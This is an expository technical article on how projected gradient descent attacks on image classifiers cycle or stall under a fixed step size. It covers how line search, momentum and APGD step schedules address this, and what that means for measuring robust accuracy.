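# Momentum and line search in gradient-based adversarial attacks: what they fix and when attacks still get stuck

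## How an attack is used to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The model is usually an image classifier. It labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for most people to notice, and the classifier then gives a different label. A model is robust at an image if no permitted change has this effect. Researchers can't try every permitted change, so they run an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for a harmful one, and count the images on which the attack fails. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD sometimes gets stuck before reaching an adversarial example that exists, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Two common fixes are line search, which chooses the length of each step by trying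 several, and momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one.

Random testing cannot replace an attack, because it is likely to miss rare failures that an attack searches for directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

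### The problem an attack solves

A classifier with K classes turns an image x into K scores, called logits, one per class. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. To turn the logits z into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The attacker works under a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Here, a single number, the perturbation budget ε, limits what the attacker may do. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet and 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Researchers choose these values so that no change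 within the budget should alter the image's true label. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers face no such limit, but argue that a model which fails even this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

The standard assumption is white-box access, meaning the attacker has the full model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients through it. This assumption deliberately favors the attacker. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

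What the attacker wants is a wrong label. That is an awkward thing to search for, because the label is constant almost everywhere and flips only at a boundary, so it has no useful slope to follow. Attacks therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that tends to rise as the model gets closer to an error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y:

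CE = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log( exp z(1) + … + exp z(K) )

With this loss written as L, the attack becomes a constrained maximisation over the altered image x′:

maximise L(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The surrogate loss can be higher on a correctly classified input than on a misclassified one. For example, with three classes of which the first is correct, logits of 1.4, 1.6 and 0 give a loss of about 0.90 and a wrong label, while logits of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 give a loss of about 1.03 and the right label. In general, with K classes, a loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above log K (2.30 for ten classes) guarantees an error. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. This is part of the reason other surrogate losses exist.

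### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard way to attack this problem. (They also used it for defence, by training networks on the images that PGD produces, a method called adversarial training.) The name says descent although the attack climbs, since going up the loss is the same as going down its negative. The attack needs a step size α and a number of iterations N, and runs as follows:

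1. Start at the clean image x, or at x plus random noise between −ε and ε on each pixel. Call this point x₀.
2. Run the current image xₜ forward through the network and then backward, to obtain the gradient of the loss: one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
3. Take a sign step. Add α to every pixel whose gradient is positive and subtract α from every pixel whose gradient is negative.
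4. Project. Move any pixel that has left the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε back to the nearer end, and clip any value below 0 or above 1.
5. Go back to line 2 until N iterations are done, or until the model misclassifies the image.

In one formula, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

The sign step discards the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits each pixel's change separately. For a small move d, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢdᵢ, where g is the gradient. If each dᵢ can be anything between −α and α, that sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues add a practical reason, that taking the sign makes the step size easier to choose because α then has the same units as ε.

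Here is one update on a three-pixel image, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. Suppose earlier updates have brought the pixel values to 0.46, 0.28 and 0.98.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Range within the budget | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Current value | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | −0.02 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| After the sign step | 0.42 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
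| After projection | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Pixel 1 moves the full 0.04. Pixel 2 overshoots its budget, and the projection returns it to 0.30. Pixel 3 would still be within its budget at 1.02, but pixel values cannot exceed 1, so it stops at 1. Pixel 2 has a gradient 75 times as large as pixel 1's but moves half as far. To first order, the update raises the loss by 0.037, compared with 0.073 without the projection. Once many pixels are at the edge of their budget, the projection can undo much of each step.

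The attack's settings matter, and they vary between studies. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 iterations with a step of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. A pixel can then move at most 0.4 in total, enough to get from the middle of its allowed range to either edge but not from one edge to the other. For CIFAR-10, they trained with 7 steps of size 2, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 with ε = 8, and used 20 such steps for their hardest test. The recipe has changed little since. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 iterations with a step of ε/4, ran the attack three times per image from different random starting points, and counted an image as broken if any run broke it.

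Most successful attacks succeed early. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an undefended ImageNet network with steps of ε/4 and needed a median of three iterations per image. But some images took thousands, and nobody knows in advance which images will need that many. Each iteration requires a forward and a backward pass, and by their count, running 1,000 iterations on every ImageNet test image takes as many passes as 100 rounds of training on the whole dataset.

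### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large models. The robust accuracy that papers report is instead the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that a particular attack fails to break.

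Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 40 of them. The reported robust accuracy is 60%. If a better attack breaks 45, the figure falls to 55%, even though the model hasn't changed. Each success proves that the model can be fooled on that image, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong label. But the surviving 55 images may still have adversarial examples within the budget that the attack missed, so the true figure is at most 55% and could be far lower. Combining the two attacks' results image by image can lower this bound further. If 3 of the first attack's 40 successes are not among the second attack's 45, the two together break 48, and the bound drops to 52%.

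Measured accuracy also fell as the attack got stronger when Mądry and colleagues tested their own MNIST network. Accuracy was 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack that takes a single sign step of length ε. It was 93.2% under 40 iterations of PGD, 91.8% under 100 iterations, and 89.3% under 100 iterations from each of 20 starting points.

A larger test set gives a better estimate of clean accuracy, but it does not correct the error caused by a weak attack, which misses the same kinds of adversarial example on new images as on old ones. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the measured risk as biased downwards for this reason. Under their stronger attack, one ImageNet defence fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to 0%, and a CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to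 below 10%.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. Such proofs exist, but for most models the bounds they give are much too low to be informative. One exception on the RobustBench leaderboard is a small network built for verification, which has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The trade-off is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, about half that of the leading entries.

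### AutoAttack as the reference figure

Because the result depends so heavily on the attack, comparisons need a fixed one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings that the user does not tune:

- APGD (Auto-PGD) on cross-entropy, a PGD variant with momentum that halves its own step size when progress slows
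- APGD on a second surrogate loss, aimed in turn at nine specific wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the individual attacks leave robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, in the order listed. Together they leave 44.04%, because the other three broke 24 images, out of 10,000, that the best single attack missed. Earlier work had put this network at 47.04%, so its robustness mostly held up, unlike that of the two defences at 75%.

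AutoAttack is the official test on RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of robustness. AutoAttack's figure is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so RobustBench has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes any lower result from another attack. The two columns agree or nearly agree for most entries, but for one model AutoAttack gives 18.50%, while running two of its component attacks for longer gives 7.40%. Using the second column can also change the ranking. The leading CIFAR-10 model on AutoAttack's figure alone would be one with 75.28%, but an attack adapted to that model lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, behind a rival at 73.71%.

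When PGD fails, the model still labels the image correctly after N iterations of changes within the allowed budget. There may be no adversarial example within that budget, or there may be one that the attack missed because it cycled among the same few points or followed a gradient that didn't lead to it. A failed run looks the same in either case, so it doesn't by itself show that the model is robust.

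## How a fixed step size makes PGD cycle or stall

An ordinary gradient step is proportional to the gradient, so it shrinks as the loss levels off near a maximum, and the iterate (the current altered image) can converge there. PGD's sign step always has size α, so once the best value for a pixel is less than α away, the next step overshoots it. The gradient then changes sign, and the following step moves the pixel back.

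Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, analysed this behaviour in RMSprop, an optimiser for training networks that acts much like sign descent when its steps are small. They studied minimising a loss, but their argument also applies to maximising one. On the curve x²/2 with a constant step η, RMSprop can end up jumping forever between +η/2 and −η/2, with the minimum halfway between. On a ten-dimensional quadratic, sign descent lowered the loss quickly and then stopped making progress. The fast start and the failure to settle both happen because a sign step ignores steepness, so it crosses flat ground as fast as steep ground and doesn't slow down at the bottom.

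Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, identify what the plain sign step leaves out. When the ℓ∞ norm measures the length of a step, the steepest way up is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (‖g‖₁ / M) · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and M bounds how quickly the gradient can change. Near a maximum inside the perturbation budget, ‖g‖₁ approaches zero and so does the step. PGD replaces the whole factor with a constant, so its step does not shrink. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting PGD as ordinary projected gradient ascent with a step size that depends on the gradient, a rule that can fail to converge even on convex problems.

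### A two-point cycle on the edge of the budget

Take an image with two pixels, a budget of ε = 0.10 and a step of α = 0.04. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes to the two pixels, and let the loss be

L = 2 − 50(δ₁ − 0.15)² − 50(δ₂ − 0.02)²

The loss peaks at (0.15, 0.02), outside the budget. The best permitted point is (0.10, 0.02), on the edge. PGD starts at the clean image, x₀, and moves as follows:

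```
change to pixel 2                     edge of the budget
                                      |
0.04                x1                x3, x5, x7 ...
                                      |
0.02                                  o              *
                                      |
0.00    x0                      x2    x4, x6, x8 ...
                                      |
        0.00        0.04        0.08  0.10           0.15
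        change to pixel 1

o = best permitted point        * = peak of the loss
```

The gradient for pixel 1 is always positive, so pixel 1 rises to the top of its range and the projection keeps it there. Pixel 2 should stop at 0.02, but steps of 0.04 can only move it from 0 to 0.04 and back. From the third step onward, the run alternates between two points, both with a loss of 1.855.

If the model mislabels the image wherever the loss exceeds 1.87, every point on the edge with δ₂ between 0.01 and 0.03 is an adversarial example. PGD jumps over these points at every iteration, so the evaluation counts the image as robust whether the attack runs for 10 iterations or 10,000.

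Doldo and colleagues illustrate the same cycle for an image that really is robust. The nearest adversarial example lies outside the perturbation budget, and the gradient points towards it. The projection keeps returning the iterate to one side or the other of the best point on the budget's edge.

### How often PGD cycles

To find out how common this is, Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 defended models from RobustBench: five for ImageNet, four for CIFAR-100 and three for CIFAR-10. Each run started at the clean image and took up to 1,000 steps of constant size ε/4. After each step, they hashed the perturbation and stopped the run if the hash matched an earlier one from the same run.

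Stopping there is safe because each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point. If iterate 60 equals iterate 58, then iterate 61 must equal iterate 59, and so on. The model has already labelled all of these points correctly, so no later iteration can produce an adversarial example. This holds only if the step size is constant, the attack uses no momentum, and the model always gives the same output for the same input.

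Measured robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all 12 models. The number of iterations fell by 42% to 92% on the ImageNet models, but by less than 2% on two of the CIFAR-100 models. Six of the 12 show the range:

| Model | Dataset | Robust accuracy | Iterations saved | Median iterations, broken images | Median iterations, surviving images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 90.8% | 3 | 82 |
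| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 41.7% | 3 | 578 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 95.6% | 3 | 37 |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 1.7% | 2 | 1,000 |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 45.8% | 3 | 442 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 96.4% | 3 | 33 |

A long PGD run spends nearly all its iterations on images that it never breaks. On ConvNeXt-L without cycle detection, these images took up 99.9% of the 29.1 million iterations. The attack usually breaks the other images within about three iterations, as it does on the undefended network. Three steps of ε/4 change a pixel by at most 3ε/4, so at least half of the broken images are misclassified before any pixel reaches its limit of ε.

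Every such run must eventually repeat a point, because there are finitely many to visit. From a clean start with steps of ε/4, each pixel value's change can take only nine values between −ε and ε, ignoring the limits on brightness. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, which makes 9³⁰⁷² possible points, so a repeat within 1,000 iterations isn't guaranteed. On the Carmon2019 model, one run entered a two-point cycle only after 845 iterations, and another entered a four-point cycle after 934. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet. On Improving_edm, at least half of the surviving images had not repeated a point by the end of the run. Improving_edm and the other model with almost no savings both use adaptive smoothing, which may be part of the reason.

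In one two-point cycle on a CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive gradient sign vectors settled at about 0.7. Since every entry is +1 or −1, this means about 85% of the entries agreed and 15% differed. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign keeps moving until it reaches its limit, so about 85% of the pixel values in that run were at the edge of their range, and the other 15% were jumping back and forth.

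When PGD returns to a point it has already visited, continuing that run is useless, but a different starting point may still lead to an adversarial example. Doldo and colleagues also tested an attack that jumps to a new random starting point whenever it detects a cycle, within a total of 500 iterations per image. Compared with stopping at the first cycle, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 percentage points on five of the seven CIFAR models. With 10,000 test images per dataset, the attack succeeded on a net 10 to 34 more images for each of those models. The restarts may have missed adversarial examples for other images.

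### Cycles, plateaus and stationary points

An attack plateaus when the best loss it has found stops rising. This always happens when the attack cycles through the same points, but it can also happen while the attack keeps reaching new ones. Croce and Hein saw plateaus when they ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss flattened after a few iterations except with very small steps, which did not give better final results. APGD reached a higher loss on the same models, so these plateaus were below the true maximum.

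A flat loss curve is weak evidence that an attack has converged. In the two-pixel example, the loss is exactly 1.855 at every iteration from the third onward, while the iterate keeps jumping and never reaches the maximum. Researchers sometimes rely on such evidence. Durgule, for example, argues that 20 steps are enough on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, because the mean loss had levelled off by then.

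The loss can also swing during an oscillation, so the result depends on when the attack stops. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) plots five attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text. With a constant step size, the loss began to oscillate strongly after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. This also happened with momentum, but gradually reducing the step size stopped it. An evaluation that checks only the last iterate can therefore count an image as robust even though the attack succeeded at an earlier step. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD implementations in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) don't check for success at intermediate steps.

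First-order stationarity is a stricter condition than a plateau. To first order, no permitted move from a stationary point raises the loss, so if PGD stops there, a better step size would not have taken it higher from that point.

### Measuring stationarity

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how far an iterate is from this condition. At the current point xₖ, with gradient g and clean image x⁰, it is the largest increase that the gradient predicts for any move within the budget:

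c(xₖ) = max ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩ over all x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. To find the maximum, move each pixel to whichever edge of its range its gradient points to. Measured from the clean image, that move is worth ε‖g‖₁. The current perturbation accounts for ⟨xₖ − x⁰, g⟩ of this, so what remains is

c(xₖ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x⁰, g⟩

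Each pixel contributes the size of its gradient times its distance from the edge that the gradient points to. The measure is never negative, and it is zero only if every pixel either has a zero gradient or is already at that edge. The formula leaves out the requirement that brightness stay between 0 and 1, so it overstates how far very dark and very bright pixels can move.

At x₃ in the two-pixel example, the perturbation is (0.10, 0.04) and the gradient is (5, −2). The first term of c is 0.10 × 7 = 0.70, and the second is 0.10 × 5 + 0.04 × (−2) = 0.42. So c = 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28, and all of it comes from pixel 2.

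| Point | Perturbation | Gradient | Loss | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | (0, 0) | (15, 2) | 0.855 | 1.70 |
| x₁ | (0.04, 0.04) | (11, −2) | 1.375 | 0.94 |
| x₂ | (0.08, 0) | (7, 2) | 1.735 | 0.34 |
| x₃, x₅, … | (0.10, 0.04) | (5, −2) | 1.855 | 0.28 |
| x₄, x₆, … | (0.10, 0) | (5, 2) | 1.855 | 0.20 |
| Best permitted point | (0.10, 0.02) | (5, 0) | 1.875 | 0 |

The value of c stays above zero throughout the cycle, even though the run would seem finished at x₃ from the loss alone. But c overestimates the remaining gain, which is only 0.02, because it extrapolates linearly from the gradient and ignores curvature.

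Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a small CIFAR-10 network. They sorted PGD's outputs into 20 groups by c, and the network had lower accuracy and higher loss on the groups with lower values. For 20 individual images, c fell towards zero as the attack went on, while the losses settled at widely different levels. Each image has its own highest possible loss, so the loss doesn't show how complete a search is, whereas the target for c is zero for every image.

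If PGD has taken enough steps to reach the edge, a value of c well above zero suggests that the steps have been cancelling out. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) proves this for a single pixel, because if the gradient had pointed the same way throughout, the pixel would be at its limit and c would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) has a related result for PGD under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the perturbation's overall length. The distance covered in that setting depends on both the length of the steps and how well successive steps align.

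A value of zero doesn't prove that the image is robust. The iterate may be at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere, or the gradient may have vanished for numerical reasons.

### Why more iterations or a different constant won't fix it

Once a run is in a cycle, further iterations only repeat it. On ConvNeXt-L, half of the surviving images had triggered the stopping rule by iteration 82, so the remaining 918 iterations would have had no effect on them. More iterations can help if the step size shrinks as the total number of iterations grows, because smaller steps mean smaller jumps around the optimum. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses a conventional rule that sets the step size to α = 2.5ε/N for N iterations, which gives steps of ε/4 for 10 iterations and ε/40 for 100.

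Steps that are too small can also make the attack stall without cycling. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) investigated why PGD had appeared weaker than the single-step fast gradient sign method on cybersecurity classifiers. Ten steps of 0.01 change a feature by at most 0.10, a third of a budget of 0.30, while the single-step attack uses the whole budget. With ten steps, PGD grew stronger at each larger step size tried, up to 0.10. To reach either edge of the allowed range from any starting point, the steps must add up to at least 2ε. Extra steps beyond that may add little. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples with steps of ε/6, using more than the 12 steps needed to total 2ε made the networks little or no more robust.

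The best fixed step size depends on the norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried six step sizes on several models and found that ε/10 worked best on average under ℓ∞, ε/4 under ℓ2 and ε/2 under ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Geometry probably explains part of the difference between ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ2 budget is a ball, and as the iterate approaches the best point on its surface, the step points more directly outward, so its sideways part shrinks. The ℓ∞ budget is a box with flat faces, where a sign step moves sideways by the full α however close the iterate is to the best point.

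It also depends on the model. In their AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein found that ε/4 with momentum was the best PGD setting on average under ℓ∞, but that the best setting varied from one classifier to the next. On one rescaled CIFAR-10 model, changing the step from ε/10 to ε/2 cut measured robust accuracy from 12.9% to 2.5%. A bound from Balles and colleagues, turned round for maximisation, helps explain why. Away from the edge of the budget, a sign step of size α raises the loss by at least

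α‖g‖₁ − α²M/2

This guaranteed gain is largest at α = ‖g‖₁/M and falls to zero at twice that step size. Gradient size and curvature vary between models and images, so the best step size does too.

The best step also changes during a single run. At the clean image in the two-pixel example, ‖g‖₁ is 17 and M is 200, so the best step is 0.085. In the cycle, only pixel 2 can still move, and a step of size α gains 2α − 50α². The run cycles because this gain is zero at α = 0.04. The gain is largest at α = 0.02, which would take pixel 2 straight to the adversarial example.

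## Choosing the step size during the attack

A line search chooses the step anew at every iteration, by checking how the loss changes along the direction that the gradient's signs give. If s is the vector of signs at the current point x, a step of size α reaches a loss of

φ(α) = L( Π( x + α · s ) )

and a line search looks for an α that makes φ large. Computing φ for one value of α takes a forward pass but no backward pass. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the path that the search follows is only straight at first, because it bends whenever a pixel reaches its limit and stops.

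### Exact search, grid search and backtracking

Exact line search takes the best step available:

```
s = signs of the gradient at x
find the α between 0 and 2ε that maximises L(Π(x + α·s))
x = Π(x + α·s)
```

Steps longer than 2ε make no difference, since 2ε takes a pixel from one edge of its range to the other. For a neural network, φ has no formula that an attacker could solve, so other methods can only approximate exact search. Golden-section search, a standard way to find the peak of a curve, needs about 11 forward passes to narrow the interval to 1% of its original length. It can miss the best step if φ has more than one peak.

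A grid search tries a short list of steps and keeps the best:

```
for each α in {2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/8}:
    trial = Π(x + α·s)
    record L(trial)
x = the trial with the highest loss
```

This grid adds five forward passes per iteration, although a GPU can process the five trials as one batch.

Backtracking starts with a long step and halves it until the loss rises by enough. The usual criterion is the Armijo test, which compares the actual gain with the gain that the gradient g predicts and requires at least a small fraction σ of it:

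```
α = α₀
repeat:
    trial = Π(x + α·s)
    if L(trial) ≥ L(x) + σ·⟨g, trial − x⟩:
        x = trial, and stop
    α = α/2
```

Backtracking adds one forward pass for each step size it tries. It often accepts the first one, but the trials must run one after another, and a batch of images takes as long as the image that needs the most halvings.

All three methods break the two-point cycle in the two-pixel example, where the model mislabels the image once the loss exceeds 1.87:

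| Method | Loss after each step | Trials | Final perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step of 0.04 | 1.375, 1.735, 1.855, 1.855, … | none | cycles |
| Exact search | 1.578, 1.875 | not applicable | (0.10, 0.02) |
| Grid from 0.20 to 0.0125 | 1.555, 1.855, 1.874 | 15 | (0.10, 0.025) |
| Backtracking from 0.04 | 1.375, 1.735, 1.855, 1.875 | 5 | (0.10, 0.02) |

Backtracking makes the same first three steps as PGD, then rejects 0.04 and accepts 0.02.

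An attack should also check the predicted label at every trial point, which requires no extra forward pass. The surrogate loss doesn't track errors perfectly, so the model may misclassify a point that the line search rejects.

In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) added backtracking to PGD with σ = 10⁻⁴. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, measured robust accuracy fell from 87.33% to 86.09%. A second network, which they trained on examples from the backtracking attack, had an accuracy of 88.71% under PGD and 88.00% with backtracking. Their formula steps along the gradient rather than its sign, so the change of direction may account for part of these differences.

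They considered backtracking to require too much computation for adversarial training, which attacks every training image repeatedly. Each search can save passes by starting from the last accepted step, as *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) does for a related training problem, but then the step can never grow again.

### What line search guarantees under an ℓ∞ budget

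Let rᵢ be the room that pixel i has left, meaning the distance from its current value to whichever limit its gradient points to. A sign step followed by projection moves the pixel towards that limit by α or by rᵢ, whichever is smaller. Every pixel therefore moves with its gradient or not at all, and the gain that the gradient predicts is

G(α) = |g₁| · min(α, r₁) + … + |gₙ| · min(α, rₙ)

These terms are never negative, and they are all zero only at a first-order stationary point. At any other point G(α) is positive, and if the loss is differentiable there, the ratio of the actual gain to G(α) approaches 1 as α shrinks. Repeated halving therefore eventually reaches a step that passes the Armijo test.

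The argument relies on the ℓ∞ projection treating each pixel separately. An ℓ2 projection rescales the whole perturbation, which can move some pixels against their gradients, so even a very short sign step may lower the loss.

The stationarity measure c gives an idea of how short the step must be. With brightness limits included, c is the sum of |gᵢ|rᵢ over all pixels. No rᵢ exceeds 2ε, so G(α) is at least αc/2ε for any step up to 2ε. If M again bounds how quickly the gradient can change, the actual gain is at least

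αc/2ε − α²M/2

which is positive for every step shorter than c/(εM). At x₃ in the two-pixel example, c is 0.28 and M is 200, so any step below 0.014 must raise the loss. The bound is cautious, since any step below 0.04 would do so.

With backtracking, each accepted step raises the loss, so the attack never returns to an earlier point and can't cycle. It also can't stall for good at a point that isn't stationary. If c stayed above some positive value, every accepted step would raise the loss by at least a fixed amount, but the loss is bounded within the budget, so c must tend to zero in a long enough run. A grid search has the same guarantee only if the grid includes a short enough step. If every candidate step lowers the loss, the attack has to stay where it is or accept a decrease, and accepting decreases makes cycles possible.

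A stationary point may still be far from the maximum. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of maximising max(x, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x = 1, but the gradient is zero at every x from −1 to 0. At these points, the attack has no direction to search along. The same is true at a local maximum, where no short step increases the objective.

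### The exception at ReLU kinks

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of such a unit jumps at zero, so the loss has kinks where it isn't differentiable and the guarantee doesn't apply. Take two pixels with ε = 0.10 and the loss

L = min( 3δ₁ − δ₂, 2δ₂ − δ₁ )

which a small ReLU network can compute. The graph consists of two sloping planes that meet in a ridge. The ridge climbs to the highest permitted loss, 0.125, at (0.075, 0.10).

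Suppose the attack starts at (0, 0.07), where the gradient is (3, −1). Exact line search takes a step of 0.03 and lands on the ridge at (0.03, 0.04), with a loss of 0.05. The gradient there is (3, −1) on one side and (−1, 2) on the other, and differentiating the ReLU network returns one of the two. With either gradient, the attack raises one pixel and lowers the other, which lowers the loss at every step size. Backtracking would keep halving the step forever, even though raising both pixels in the ratio 3 to 4 would increase the loss.

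Xiong and Hsieh state that a small enough step always passes the Armijo test, but this is only true where the loss is differentiable, so an implementation needs a limit on the number of halvings. An attack rarely lands exactly on a kink, where the loss is not differentiable, unless its line search is exact. Near a kink, however, only very short steps raise the loss, and progress can become extremely slow.

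Combining gradients from both sides solves the problem in this example. The shortest weighted average of (3, −1) and (−1, 2) is (0.6, 0.8), which points straight up the ridge. PyGRANSO, the general-purpose optimiser that Liang and colleagues adapted for attacks, uses this idea to decide when to stop. It treats a point as nearly stationary only if it finds a combination of recent gradients that is close to zero.

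### APGD: a few checks instead of a search

APGD adjusts its step size without any extra passes. Croce and Hein designed it to explore the whole budget with long steps first and then refine the best point with shorter ones. With η for the current step size, each iteration works as follows:

1. Take a sign step of size η from xₖ and project the result. Call this point z.
2. Combine the move towards z with the previous move: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).
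3. If xₖ₊₁ has the highest loss so far, store it as the best point.
4. If this iteration is a checkpoint, decide whether to halve η.

The first iteration is a plain sign step because there is no previous move. The initial η is 2ε, so z starts with every pixel that has a nonzero gradient at the limit of the budget. The 0.25 term is the momentum, which Croce and Hein included so that earlier moves keep some influence while the steps are this large.

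At a checkpoint, APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a two-point cycle, in which at most half the steps raise the loss. It misses a run that raises the loss four times, returns to its starting point and repeats, because 80% of those steps raise the loss. The second condition detects that run because its best loss stays the same. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best point found so far.

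The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the total iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD can therefore halve its step at most eight times, from 2ε to ε/128.

Unlike backtracking, APGD accepts every step, even one that lowers the loss, and it may not react to a cycle for some time. In the two-pixel example with 100 iterations, pixel 2 soon starts jumping between about −0.043 and 0.043 and continues until the checkpoint at iteration 22. Backtracking finds the adversarial example on its fourth step. But APGD needs only one forward and one backward pass per iteration, like plain PGD, and the user chooses only the number of iterations. Other attacks have adopted its step-size rule, including the conjugate-gradient attack in *Diversified Adversarial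 Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022).

APGD also has no test for whether it has finished. Liang and colleagues ran it for 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and for 1,000 on 85 ImageNet images. It often found its best loss after iteration 100, where AutoAttack stops by default, so they concluded that AutoAttack usually stops too early. These runs are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because APGD stretches its step-size schedule to fit the number of iterations. In a run of 500, it can't reduce its initial step size until iteration 110, so we should expect it to find its best loss late. A run of 100 would have reached small steps much sooner.

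### Schedules fixed in advance

A simpler option is to shrink the step on a timetable, whatever the loss does. Cosine decay over T iterations sets the step at iteration t to ε(1 + cos(πt/T)), which falls smoothly from 2ε to zero. Another schedule starts at 2ε and divides the step by ten at iterations 60 and 85 out of 100. The table compares both with APGD when it halves at every checkpoint:

| Iteration | Cosine decay | Tenfold drops | APGD, halving every time |
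|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95ε | 2ε | 2ε |
| 30 | 1.59ε | 2ε | ε |
| 50 | ε | 2ε | 0.5ε |
| 75 | 0.29ε | 0.2ε | 0.125ε |
| 95 | 0.01ε | 0.02ε | 0.016ε |

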